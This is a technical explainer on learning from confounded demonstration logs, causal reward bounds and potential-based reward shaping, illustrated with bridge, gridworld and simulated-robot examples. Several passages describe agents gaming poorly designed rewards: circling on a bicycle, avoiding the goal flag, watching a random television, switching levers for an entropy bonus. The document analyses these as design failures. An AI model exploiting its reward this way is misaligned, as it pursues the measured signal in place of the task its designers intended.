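E[r | a] − E[r | do(a)] = Σ P(u) E[r | a, u] (P(a | u)/P(a) − 1).

The right-hand side is the covariance, across variants, between the action's reward and the expert's probability of taking it, divided by P(a). For crossing, the covariance is 0.7 × 10 − 1 × 0.7 = 6.3, and dividing by P(a) = 0.7 gives 9, the gap between the recorded 10 and the actual 1.

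An action's recorded average reward is accurate if the action gives the same reward in every variant, as the road does, or if the expert takes it equally often in every variant. Experts tend to use an action where its reward is high, so recorded averages are often too high. They can also be too low, when an action is the best one available in a variant where every action's reward is low.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from the video game Pong. An expert that sees the whole screen tends to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent is in a corner and cannot return it. To a learner that cannot see the opponent, centre shots look more effective than they are. Li and colleagues trained two standard deep-learning agents, one with memory, on recordings of such an expert, and neither learned to play effectively. *Confounding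 Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) reports a similar failure with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. An agent that could not sense the angle of its thigh joint reached less than half the performance of one that could, and good recordings from the second agent did not help it.

### What the records do establish

The log contains the reward for crossing on the 70 per cent of bridges that the expert crossed. What is missing is the average reward z that crossing would have earned on the rest. The value of crossing blindly is therefore 0.7 × 10 + 0.3z. If the designer knows only that rewards lie between −20 and 10, this value is between 7 − 6 = 1 and 7 + 3 = 10. For the road, the recorded part is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and the missing part is between 0.7 × (−20) = −14 and 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the value is between −12.8 and 8.2. In general, E[r | do(a)] lies between

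P(a)E[r | a] + (1 − P(a))r_min and P(a)E[r | a] + (1 − P(a))r_max.

| Choice | Recorded average | Bounds | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 10 | 1 to 10 | 1 |
| Take the long road | 4 | −12.8 to 8.2 | 4 |
| Inspect, then choose | none | −20 to 10 | 7.2 |

The intervals for crossing and for the road overlap, so the learner cannot tell which is better. More records of the same kind would make the estimates of P(a) and E[r | a] more precise, but they would not narrow the intervals, because the width of each, (1 − P(a))(r_max − r_min), does not depend on the number of records.

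Bounds of this form from a single log can never rule out an action. Suppose we want to show that crossing is better than taking the road. On every trip where the expert crossed, the road might have earned the maximum, which is at least what crossing earned. On every trip where the expert took the road, crossing might have earned the minimum. The log is therefore always consistent with the road being at least as good, and the same argument works for any other pair of actions.

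The learner's best choice is to inspect (the last row of the table), which averages 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2. But the log contains no inspections, because the expert already knew each bridge's condition. In general, an expert who sees more than the learner will rarely demonstrate the information-gathering that the learner needs.

### Q-learning inside the bounds

Zhang and Zavlanos compute their reward bounds with a linear programme, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under constraints. They assume each trip has a hidden list of the reward that every action would earn. With three actions and two possible rewards, there are 2³ = 8 such lists. The programme assigns a probability to every pairing of an expert's action with a list, requires the totals to match the log, and finds the highest and lowest possible E[r | do(a)]. With only the log, it gives the same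 bounds as the formula above. But a designer who already knows the effect of some other action can add that as a constraint, which may narrow the interval.

The same method works for transitions. A probability cannot be below 0 or above 1, so the chance of reaching state s′ when the learner takes a lies between P(s′, a) and P(s′, a) + 1 − P(a), where P(s′, a) is the share of records in which the expert took a and reached s′. Another optimisation then finds the rewards and transitions within these intervals that maximise or minimise the state values. This gives upper and lower bounds on Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards.

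Q-learning is a common algorithm that estimates Q(s, a) from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Zhang and Zavlanos modify it so that any new estimate outside the bounds is moved to the nearest bound. This removes large errors early in training, and the estimates can still converge to the true value because it always lies within the bounds. They also modify an algorithm that explores by adding a bonus to actions it has seldom tried. They cap its optimistic estimates at the upper bound so that it wastes fewer trials on poor actions.

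Both algorithms were tested on a grid of 25 squares with a red and a green goal. The hidden variable u is 1 in 80 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest. The red goal pays 10 with probability 0.6 when u = 0 and 0.1 when u = 1, while the green goal pays 5 with probability 0.3 when u = 0 and 0.8 when u = 1. The expert sees u, takes the best action 70 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. From one square beside the red goal, stepping into it earns 1.2 on average. The expert takes that step mostly when u = 0, so the average in the recorded data is 3.6. The bounds on the true average are 0.012 and 8.592. A learner that treated the recorded averages as the true ones headed for the red goal and earned far less than those averages predicted.

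That failure may be exaggerated. The published table gives a recorded average of 1.89 for one step into the green goal, which matches an expert that does the opposite of the stated policy at that square. The stated policy would give about 3.7, slightly more than the 3.6 for red, so with data from that policy the learner might have chosen the green goal. The figures for the red goal are consistent with the stated policy.

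In another test, u changed the robot's chance of moving upwards. At one square the true chance was 0.18, the recorded chance was 0.46, and the bounds were 0.102 and 0.882. In both tests, the algorithms needed fewer samples with the bounds than without them, averaged over ten runs. The conditions were favourable, because Zhang and Zavlanos calculated the bounds from exact probabilities instead of a finite log. In the reward test, they also treated all but four of the rewards as known.

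### Blending the expert's policies or copying the best-looking one

Large or continuous state spaces need another approach. *Learning without Knowing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) begins with an example in which two obvious methods fail. The example has two equally likely variants and two actions. The actions give rewards of 1 and 3 in one variant, and 11 and 10 in the other. The expert sees the variant and picks the better action nine times in ten.

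The recorded rewards average 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10 for the first action and 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.7 for the second. Without seeing the variant, a learner would average 6 from the first action and 6.5 from the second. A learner that copies the action with the higher recorded average picks the first and averages 6. One that copies the expert's recorded proportions uses each action half the time and averages 6.25. The learner's best policy is always to take the second action. That action has a poor record because the expert used it mainly in the variant where both actions give low rewards.

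Liu and colleagues sort the expert's recorded episodes into clusters and train one policy to copy each cluster. The learner then tries these policies in new episodes, favouring those that might still be the best, and improves the one it is using. The log gives bounds that limit how optimistic the learner can be about each policy. The lower bound is the one given above. If the expert's choice is always the best for the variant it sees, the upper bound can be the expert's average return, because a learner that sees less cannot do better on average. In the bridge example, this average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, so the upper bound for crossing falls from 10 to 8.2 and the upper bound for the road stays the same.

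They tested this with a simulated racing car whose sensors detect only nearby track boundaries. The track is straight in 70 per cent of episodes and curved in the rest, and the expert knows which. From 300 recorded runs, the learner derived one policy for each kind of track. The straight-track policy had an average return of 0.479 in the records, but its true average was −0.10 when it was used without information about the kind of track. The curved-track policy had a recorded average of 0.244 and a true average of 0.22, so it was the better choice despite its lower recorded return.

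The upper bound for both policies was 0.407, the expert's average return. The lower bound was −2.69 for the better policy and −0.89 for the worse one, so the bounds could not identify the right policy in advance. They helped during the new trials by curbing excessive optimism. Over ten runs, the learner with bounds found a good policy faster, and with less variation, than a learner without them or one that started from a single imitated policy.

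### Copying actions when the log has no rewards

Logs of human experts often contain no rewards, so the learner can only imitate. In the bridge example, a learner that copies the expert's proportions crosses a random 70 per cent of bridges and earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents algorithms that learn a policy at least as good as the expert's from confounded demonstrations. This is possible only under certain conditions. For example, the expert at the bridge averages 8.2, but no policy that starts without knowing the bridge's condition can exceed 7.2.

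*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes variables hidden only from the learner from those the expert could not see either. If the expert saw the variable, a learner with memory can sometimes infer it from the history of the episode and then act as the expert would. For example, a robot arm can infer a load's weight from how slowly it rose, and then imitate an expert who knew the weight. A variable that the expert also could not see acts as noise in the demonstrations and can create false correlations between observations and actions.

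A learner may also do better by ignoring some of what it observes. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot in a maze. The expert knows which way its body is facing, but the imitator has only a compass. Wind disturbs the compass and also pushes the robot. In the demonstrations, the compass tends to point east when the expert turns right, because an eastward gust causes both. An imitator that learns this association turns into walls when the wind changes. Given a diagram of which variables influence which, a graphical test identifies the observations that the imitator can safely use. Here, these are position, joint angles and speed, but not the compass.

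Choosing the right observations is not enough on long tasks. An earlier method used them to copy the expert's actions directly, and it reached 88.9 per cent of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, 71.2 per cent in a large one and 30.8 per cent when a humanoid robot had to walk through a medium maze. Its small errors accumulated until it reached places that the demonstrations did not cover. Tagor and colleagues combined the same choice of observations with algorithms that also learn from their own practice, and these averaged about 90 per cent of the expert's success rate across all the tasks. Methods that used every observation almost always failed. The results come from simulations in which the researchers built the confounding and knew the causal diagram. A designer who draws the diagram wrongly might keep an observation that should be left out, such as the compass.

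### Policies that use only stable relationships

The compass is an example of a wider problem, in which the link between an observation and a hidden variable differs between places. Suppose crews in one region repaint bridges after repairing them, while owners in another region paint over rot. A robot trained in the first region will learn to cross freshly painted bridges, and it will cross the weak ones in the second region too.

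In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) study this in offline contextual bandits, where an agent observes some variables, makes one decision, receives one reward and learns only from a log. In their main example, the agent observes X₁ and X₂ but not U, which adds to the reward for one action and subtracts from the reward for the other. X₁ equals γU plus noise, where γ depends on the environment. If γ is 1 in training and −1 after deployment, a high X₁ indicates a high U in training but a low U afterwards. Suppose U and the noise each have a standard normal distribution and the actions are otherwise equal. Compared with ignoring X₁, choosing by its sign then gains 0.56 per decision on average in training and loses 0.56 after deployment.

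A set of observed variables is invariant if, for policies that use only that set, the distribution of reward given those variables is the same in every environment. In the example, X₂ alone is invariant, and any set that includes X₁ is not. An invariant policy uses only an invariant set.

Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the best invariant policy in the training environments does at least as well, in every environment, as any policy that always takes the same action. It also has the highest worst-case reward of all policies if two conditions hold. First, every hidden variable must affect the reward directly. Second, for every environment, there must be another in which the observations look the same overall but the unstable ones carry no information about the hidden variables. Without the second condition, the link between paint and soundness might be useful in every environment, though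 to different degrees, and a policy that ignored it would lose reward without any benefit.

All this matters only if a relevant variable is hidden. The framework assumes that environments differ in how common each situation is, but that the full situation and the action determine the reward in the same way in every environment. If the agent observes every relevant variable, the best action in a given situation is therefore the same everywhere, and the designer can pool all the data and use ordinary methods. If the agent doesn't observe U, two situations that look identical to it can have different best actions in different environments.

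To find the invariant sets, the designer needs logs from several environments. The recorded policy may have used X₁, so the method resamples the log to imitate a policy that does not. It then tests whether the unexplained part of the reward has the same distribution in every environment. In simulations with 1,000 to 81,000 observations, the test usually accepted X₂, and it accepted the other sets less often as the number of observations grew. The guarantee also requires that any relationship that is stable across the training environments remains stable in new ones, and no test on the training data can confirm that.

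The researchers applied the method to records of 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose depends partly on genes. They trained on three groups of clinics, roughly corresponding to continents, and tested on a fourth. Invariant policies did about as well as ordinary ones. The researchers then hid the two genetic factors and added an artificial variable whose link with them changed between groups. With this change, invariant policies did better than ordinary ones in most test groups, but in one the method failed to detect that the artificial variable was unstable.

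This does not solve the problem in the bridge log, because Saengkyongam and colleagues assume that the recorded policy used only variables the learner also sees, and the expert at the bridge used a variable hidden from the learner. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) addresses transfer to a new domain from a log in which an unrecorded variable influenced both actions and rewards.

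### Are the bounds too wide to use?

The intervals at the bridge are 9 and 21 wide on a scale of 30, and neither rules out the other choice, so a designer could reasonably object that the exercise has achieved little. The problem gets worse over many steps because the uncertainty at each step adds to that of later ones.

One approach is to choose the action with the highest lower bound, which comes with a guarantee. Li and colleagues do this for tasks with many steps. Their algorithm uses the recorded reward and next state when the expert's action matches the one being evaluated. Otherwise it assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst possible next state. They report that this consistently beat the standard algorithm in 12 Atari games where the expert and learner had different views of the screen. Their theorem assumes that the hidden variable is drawn anew at every step, as a gust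 of wind might be.

At the bridge, however, the same rule makes the robot cross, because the lower bound is 1 for crossing and −12.8 for the road. Crossing does average 1, so the guarantee holds, but the road averages 4. The rule favours crossing partly because the expert crossed more often, so its lower bound depends less on worst-case assumptions. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a stricter rule, which acts only when the lower bound passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0, this rule still allows crossing.

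Logs from several experts can narrow the intervals. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) computes an upper bound from each log, keeps the smallest, and uses it as the potential for reward shaping. In the paper's example, a walking robot's best possible return is 5.0 from an unstable posture and 5.5 from a stable one. Taken at face value, a competent demonstrator's log gives 10 for both, and an incompetent one's gives −23 and −42. The combined upper bounds are 9.0 and 9.5. These are far above the true values but rank the postures correctly, although the theorem guarantees only that they are upper bounds.

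The gain from adding experts depends on how differently they behave. Ten experts who all cross only sound bridges provide no more information than one. If a reckless driver had crossed only the weak bridges, its log would give an upper bound of 0.3 × (−20) + 0.7 × 10 = 1 on the value of crossing. The careful expert's log gives a lower bound of 1, so the two logs together would determine the value exactly. However, few datasets will include such a reckless driver.

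An analyst can also assume a limit on the strength of the confounding, which is called sensitivity analysis. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who chooses treatments partly on intuition that the chart does not record. The analyst states how much such unrecorded factors could matter and calculates the resulting range of estimates. The analyst can trust the estimate if the range is narrow, but should collect more data if it is wide.

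In the bridge example, suppose that crossing earns at most d less on the bridges the expert avoided than on those it crossed. Crossing is then worth at least 10 − 0.3d, which is more than the road's 4 if d is below 20. The true difference is 30. A designer who assumed 15 would calculate a lower bound of 5.5 and send the robot across. It seems safer to find the value of d at which the decision would change, here 20, and ask whether a difference that large is plausible. In this case it clearly is, because a collapse makes a difference of 30.

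New trials can supply the rewards missing from the log. A few trips along the road would show that it earns 4, but only trials on the bridge can show what crossing earns. An algorithm that explores optimistically would try crossing first, because crossing has an upper bound of 10 and the road has one of 8.2. Five blind crossings have an 83 per cent chance of including at least one collapse. A collapse may not matter in a simulator. With real bridges, it would be better to have someone inspect a few that the expert avoided, since only those have no crossing reward in the log.

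Wide bounds can still be useful if the designer applies them to the chance of harm instead of the reward. None of the recorded crossings ended in a collapse, and the log has no crossings for the other 30 per cent of bridges, so the chance of a collapse when crossing blindly is between 0 and 0.3. If the limit is 5 per cent, the designer cannot approve crossing, and the robot takes the road, which has no bridge. This test is very strict because the upper bound on the chance of harm is never below 1 − P(a), where P(a) is the probability that the expert took action a. Without other knowledge, an action can pass a 5 per cent limit only if the expert took it at least 95 per cent of the time.

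## Reward shaping in theorems and small experiments

When a task's reward comes too rarely to learn from, designers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. A robot rewarded only for deliveries may wander for thousands of episodes before it makes one by chance, so a designer might add a bonus for getting closer to the customer. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

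For example, suppose the agent earns 1 for each metre it gets closer to a goal 1,000 metres away. Riding straight there earns 1,000. Riding in a circle 50 metres across earns 50 per lap, because the agent gets 50 metres closer on one half of the lap and 50 metres further away on the other. After 20 laps it has earned as much as it would have by reaching the goal, and it can keep circling until the episode ends. If it also lost 1 for each metre it moved away, each lap would earn nothing.

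### Potentials and the telescoping sum

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, proved that a general version of this remedy never changes which policies are optimal. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), called its potential. For each move from s to s′, the designer then adds this amount to the reward:

F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Over N steps, the discounted total of these additions is

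(γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)) + γ(γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)) + … + γᴺ⁻¹(γφ(s_N) − φ(s_N₋₁)).

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once added and once subtracted, with the same power of γ. These pairs cancel, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and only the two ends remain:

γᴺφ(s_N) − φ(s₀).

The agent cannot influence φ(s₀), because the episode has already started there. If the other term is zero, shaping adds −φ(s₀) to every policy's return, so the policies that were best before are still best.

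That other term vanishes in a task that never ends, if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. Suppose a delivery is worth 8 and ends the episode, and the potential is 10 at the customer's door and 0 after the delivery. If time runs out while the robot is at the door and nobody resets the potential to zero, the robot keeps the 10, so it does better by waiting outside than by delivering.

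The γ in the shaping formula must also match the discount factor in the agent's return. If the designer leaves it out and adds φ(s′) − φ(s), the agent in effect receives an extra reward of (1 − γ)φ(s) for every step it spends in state s. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 100, the extra reward is 1 per step, enough to cancel a time penalty of the same size. With the correct formula, an agent that arrives from a state of zero potential gains 99 and then loses 1 on every step it stays. If it stays forever, those losses, discounted to the moment of arrival, total 99 and cancel the gain.

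The theorem has a converse, which Lidayan and colleagues prove in a more general setting. If a shaping reward does not have this form, it changes the best policy in some task. To build such a task, they construct a particular potential φ from the shaping reward and take a move on which the shaping reward differs from γφ(s′) − φ(s) by Δ. The task has two options, one of which is truly better by Δ/2, but the shaping favours the other by Δ. A reward of another form may still be harmless in the task at hand, but the designer has to check.

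### A fee that removes a hedge

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot wants to discourage delays and subtracts 1.5 from the reward whenever the robot pauses. The robot has to pause to inspect the bridge. With one bridge in ten weak, inspecting had an expected return of 8.4 and crossing at once had 7. The penalty lowers the return from inspecting to 6.9, so the robot now crosses without inspecting, and its chance of a collapse rises from 0 to 0.1. Any penalty above 1.4 has this effect. The opposite mistake is to add a bonus of 1.5 for each inspection, which exceeds the 1 that inspecting subtracts. A robot that can inspect without limit will then do nothing else, as in the bicycle example.

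A potential can discourage the same pause without changing the decision. Suppose the potential is 2 on the bank, 0.5 beside an inspected bridge and 0 at the end of the trip, with no discounting. Pausing to inspect then adds 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, the same as the fee. Finishing the trip from there adds 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, for a total of −2. Finishing directly from the bank also adds −2, so every route loses the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

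| Choice | Task reward alone | With the fee | With the potential | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Take the long road | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Inspect, then choose | 8.4 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 0 |

If potentials shift every total equally, it may seem odd that they can help at all. They help because a learner starts with poor estimates of those totals. Take two Q-learning agents that receive the same sequence of experience. One starts with all its estimates at zero and receives shaped rewards. The other receives only the task's reward, but its first estimate for every action in state s is φ(s). Suppose that at some moment each estimate of the shaped agent is lower than the other's by φ(s). Its next update moves towards

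r + γφ(s′) − φ(s) + γ(max Q(s′, a′) − φ(s′)) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − φ(s),

which is again lower by φ(s). The difference therefore persists, and since it is the same for every action in a state, both agents rank the actions identically. Li and colleagues credit this result to a 2003 paper by Wiewiora. A potential thus acts as a first guess about how good each state is, which experience later corrects.

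The ideal φ(s) is the optimal value of state s, which is the highest return the agent can expect from it. With this choice, the best action has an average shaped reward of zero and every other action has a lower average, so the agent could act optimally by looking one step ahead. Designers don't know these values before training, so they estimate them from their own knowledge or from a log.

### Potentials that depend on what the agent has learned

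A potential over physical states cannot assign value to information. When a robot inspects a bridge, for example, its physical state stays the same and only its information changes. Lidayan and colleagues therefore define potentials over the states of a Bayes-adaptive MDP, which include the agent's whole history as well as its physical state.

They split the value of such a state into two parts. The value of opportunity is the return that an optimal agent could expect from the physical state with only its original knowledge. The value of information is how much the history adds to that return. On the bank, the value of opportunity is 8.4, since an uninformed robot would inspect. If the robot learns that the bridge is sound, it can expect 10, so the value of information is 1.6. If it learns that the bridge is weak, it can expect 4, so the value is −4.4. By this definition, bad news has a negative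 value even though the robot is better off knowing. The average is 0.9 × 1.6 − 0.1 × 4.4 = 1, which equals the amount that inspecting subtracts from the reward, because the 8.4 already assumes that the robot will inspect.

Many common reward bonuses approximate one of these parts. A bonus for visiting new places approximates the value of information, and a bonus for being near the goal approximates the value of opportunity. Such bonuses mislead the agent when they approximate the real value poorly. In a well-known example, an agent rewarded for seeing things it failed to predict may stay in front of a television that changes channel at random, because it can never predict the next channel, even though it learns nothing useful from watching.

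The caterpillar that hatches on a weed shows why learners need help in valuing information. Eating the weed earns 21 per step, and moving between plants subtracts 5. The neighbouring bush earns 150 per step in one case out of ten and otherwise nothing. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed for ever is worth 21/0.05 = 420. The value of exploring has to allow for a return to the weed if the bush is empty:

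−5 + 0.95 × [0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × (−4.75 + 0.9025 × 420)] ≈ 600.

Many common algorithms choose as if they would never revise the choice later. Such an algorithm values staying at the weed at 420, and moving to the bush and remaining there whatever it finds at 280, so it never leaves the weed. Its probabilities are correct, but it undervalues the trip by more than half because it doesn't account for the option of turning back.

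### Training a learner instead of a policy

Lidayan and colleagues first apply their potentials to meta-learning, in which an outer program trains an agent's way of learning over many tasks. Only the outer program receives the shaping rewards, because the agent's history includes the rewards it receives, and shaping rewards there could distort its belief. The telescoping proof then works as before, with φ(h) for a history h in place of φ(s). The learning strategy that is best with shaping is also Bayes-optimal for the real tasks, and any other strategy falls short of it by the same amount with or without shaping.

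The researchers tested this on a slot machine with two arms. One arm, chosen at random, pays out with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, and the agent has ten pulls. Early in training the agents switched arms too often, so the researchers set the potential to the number of times the agent had pulled whichever arm first paid out, and to zero at the last pull. Averaged over ten runs, the outer program found good strategies sooner with this potential than without shaping, and it still ended with an optimal one.

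Giving the agents the same count directly as a reward made them stick too firmly to the first arm that won. That is usually the right arm, but if an agent switches arms after every failure, the poor arm will win first in about 6 per cent of tasks. After one win and two losses on an arm, the odds are nine to one that it is the poor one, and the agent should leave it. But the direct reward grows with every pull of that arm and soon exceeds the reward of 1 for a real win, so the agent stays.

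### An extra condition for ordinary learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a single policy and evaluates it by its return in one episode. The history keeps growing across episodes, and resetting the potential to zero each time would make no sense because the agent retains what it has learned. Over an episode of N steps starting at training step t, the discounted shaping rewards therefore sum to γᴺφ(h_t₊N) − φ(h_t). The first term depends on what the policy did in the episode, so shaping can unfairly favor some policies.

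Lidayan and colleagues prove that this advantage fades if the potential is bounded and never decreases during training. Because the potential can only rise and has a ceiling, for any tolerance ε there is some point after which it rises by less than ε in total. From then on, the policy with the best shaped return has a real return within ε of the best possible. The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length, and if an episode ends early, the designer has to give the remaining shaping rewards at once. The theorem puts no limit on how long the fading takes.

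In a test of reward shaping with 100 levers, one lever gives a reward of 10 and the others give nothing. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. With γ = 0.9 and n levers tried, shaping adds 0.9(n + 1) − n to the reward for a new lever and 0.9n − n for an old one, so it always adds 0.9 more for a new lever. Once the agent has tried all 100, shaping adds −10 to every pull, and only the real reward differs between levers. The agent tried more levers with shaping than without it, and then settled on the right one.

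For comparison, the agent received a bonus of ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls, which rewards variety. An agent that always pulls the right lever earns 10 per step and no bonus. One that spreads its pulls over ten levers, including the right one, earns 1 per step in real reward and about 23 in bonus (using natural logarithms). In the experiment, the agent never stopped switching between the right lever and the others.

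Mountain Car is a harder test, with continuous positions and speeds. A weak car in a valley has to rock backwards and forwards to climb out, and it loses 1 per step until it reaches a flag or 200 steps have passed. Lidayan and colleagues tried three additions:

- A direct reward of four times the car's distance from the bottom of the valley made the car climb further early on. But whenever this distance exceeds 0.25, the bonus outweighs the time penalty, and the car learned to stay on the slopes and avoid the flag.
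- With the current distance as a potential, the car did not learn to avoid the flag, but it also learned no faster than without shaping, perhaps because each climb led to a loss when the car rolled back.
- With a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far as the potential, the car learned to reach the flag sooner. Rolling back no longer lowered the potential.

They also fixed the television problem in a corridor of eight squares, where the television is near the start and the only real reward is at the far end. With a strong enough reward for prediction errors, the agent reliably ended up watching television. The researchers replaced that reward with two potentials. One measured how unfamiliar a square was to a fixed model, and the other recorded the best accuracy the agent's own predictions had reached so far on a fixed set of moves. The agent then found the real reward sooner than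 an agent without shaping and kept collecting it. Since the researchers wrote the fixed model by hand for this corridor, the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how to find such potentials in a large task.

### Potentials from a confounded log

Li and colleagues take their potentials from logs of earlier behaviour, which may be confounded. In their example, a robot walks down a hallway in small or big steps. From a stable posture, a small step moves it forward and keeps it stable, while a big step leaves it in place and unbalances it. From an unstable posture, the robot has to match a step size chosen by a hidden coin toss. If it succeeds, it moves forward and becomes stable. Otherwise it stays in place, still unstable, and loses 1. Each move forward earns 1.

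An expert who sees the coin toss always recovers from an unstable posture, so the posture looks harmless in the expert's log. An incompetent demonstrator who also sees the toss always picks the wrong step size. A learner that can't see the toss should take small steps and stay stable.

| Source of the potential | Unstable | Stable | Added for becoming stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's true optimum | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
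| Competent expert's log | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Incompetent demonstrator's log | −23 | −42 | −19 |
| Causal upper bounds | 9.0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

Shaping with potentials from the expert's log adds no reward for becoming stable, and potentials from the other log add a large penalty. The causal bounds are much higher than the true values, but both add 0.5 because shaping depends only on differences between potentials.

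However, the published figures are inconsistent. An appendix gives the bounds as 7.6 and 9.3. Under the printed rules, a stable robot can earn 10 by taking ten small steps, which is more than the stated optimum of 5.5 and either figure for the bound. The optimum from an unstable start would be 9. The published figures probably come from a slightly different version of the task. Being stable is better under either set of numbers, so the example still illustrates how a log can reverse the order of two states.

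To derive the bounds, Li and colleagues start from the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the reward of the best action plus the expected value of the next state. Write P(x | s) for the share of visits to s on which the expert took action x. As with the bridge log, the other visits count as if x had earned the highest possible reward b, and now also as if it had led to the best state there is. The upper bound V̄ therefore satisfies

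V̄(s) = max over x of [ P(x | s)(R̃(s, x) + E V̄(s′)) + (1 − P(x | s))(b + max V̄(s″)) ],

where R̃ is the average recorded reward, E V̄(s′) averages over the recorded next states, and the last maximum runs over all states. The computer starts at the end of the episode and works backwards.

The bound's excess over the recorded rewards grows with each step. If the expert takes each of two actions half the time, every recorded reward is 0.5, and the maximum reward is 1, each step adds 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 to the bound. Over 20 steps the bound reaches 15, while the recorded rewards total 10. The derivation also assumes that the hidden variable is drawn afresh at each step, so it does not cover a bridge that stays weak for the whole episode.

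The published procedure also differs from the theorem in how it treats actions the expert never took in a state. The equation gives such an action the highest possible value, while the procedure leaves it out. With a log from a driver who always used the long road, the procedure would set the bound for the bank at 4, although the robot can get 8.4 by inspecting. Better logs would not correct the error, because the method keeps the lowest bound from any log. A potential that is too low still leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it no longer meets the conditions of the theorem about learning speed.

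That theorem concerns a version of Q-learning that adds a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. Li and colleagues start its estimates at zero, shape its rewards and scale the bonus by the largest potential. The potentials must be at least as high as the true optimal values and no higher than the episode length H. The bound on total regret grows with H⁵ for actions that these potentials mark as clearly poor, and with H⁶ for the rest. In episodes of 20 steps, the difference is a factor of 20, before constants. Their formula for the shaping reward, as first stated, takes both potentials from the same time step, so the shaping rewards do not telescope if potentials change between steps. The algorithm itself avoids this problem by using the next step's potential for the next state.

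### Lava and hidden wind

Li and colleagues tested the method in small gridworlds with lava. The agent receives a reward of -0.1 for each step, 0.2 for a coin, 0 for the goal and -1 for lava. Reaching the goal or touching lava ends the episode. Wind pushes the agent as it moves, so an agent that steps right in a north wind lands one square down and to the right. Only the demonstrators can observe the wind; it is hidden from the learner.

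In the easier of two lava crossings, the wind blows from the north 80 per cent of the time and the air is otherwise still. One demonstrator cautiously follows an L-shaped path around the lower and left sides. Another crosses along the northern edge of the lava, but moves only when there is no wind. A third moves at random. The log omits the wind, so the northern route looks short and safe. A learner that takes this route has an 80 per cent chance of being blown into the lava on each step beside the lava, and would survive three such steps less than 1 per cent of the time. In the harder crossing, the north wind blows 70 per cent of the time and there are coins on the northern bank. A maze has three coins. The learner has a good chance of getting only one, and the other two are practical only for an agent that can observe the wind.

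For comparison, the researchers also built potentials by taking the values in the logs at face value, using the lowest, average or highest value across the three logs. In a world with no lava, all the shaped learners had similar regret. In the lava worlds, the face-value potentials slowed learning because they drew the agent towards routes where it kept incurring penalties because of the wind. With the causal bounds, the agent settled on the safe route much sooner. The researchers also measured the share of squares in which the final policy picks an optimal action.

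| Potential | No lava | Easy crossing | Hard crossing | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Lowest recorded value | 72% | 49% | 30% | 24% |
| Average recorded value | 74% | 50% | 49% | 24% |
| Highest recorded value | 73% | 52% | 59% | 33% |
| Causal upper bound | 76% | 70% | 81% | 90% |

The first row is weak evidence about shaping, because the unshaped algorithm assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and starts with estimates far too high for a world where most rewards are negative. The comparison with the other potentials is fairer, because those learners differ only in the potential. It uses three random seeds, but the gap in the maze is large. BCQ, a deep-learning method that learns from logged data, did slightly better than the causal bounds where there was no lava (79 per cent) and worse in the three lava worlds (50 to 67 per cent).

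### From grids to simulated robots

Exact bounds require a table of states and actions, which can't be built for a robot with continuous joint angles. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (February 2026) adapts the method with neural networks and several approximations. It replaces the equation's maximum over all actions with an average over the logged ones, assuming the expert was competent, and replaces the best state anywhere with the best state near the current one. Since any exact action has zero probability on a continuous scale, it uses a probability density instead, which can exceed 1. The result may no longer be an upper bound, but using it as a potential still leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

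The experiments covered 18 test cases across six simulated tasks, each with one or more sensor readings hidden from the learner. The logs came from agents that had all the readings. SAC, a standard learner, scored higher with the new potentials than without shaping in 15 cases, though often by less than the variation between runs. For a one-legged hopping robot without its thigh angle, the new potentials raised the best return from 1,450 to 2,762, while potentials that ignored confounding lowered it from the unshaped 1,450 to 1,096. With four of the same robot's position readings hidden, the new potentials barely changed the return (304 without them and 305 with them). For a four-legged robot that lacked one rotation speed reading, they reduced the return from 3,750 to 2,963.

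The strongest rival was SAC with memory. Relative to plain SAC, its scores averaged 1.93, compared with 1.29 for the new potentials, but its median was lower, at 0.89 compared with 1.09. When a running robot could not observe the angle of its front tip, the learner with memory scored 7,957 and the learner with shaped rewards scored 2,055, but on the two-legged and four-legged walkers, memory did far worse than no memory.

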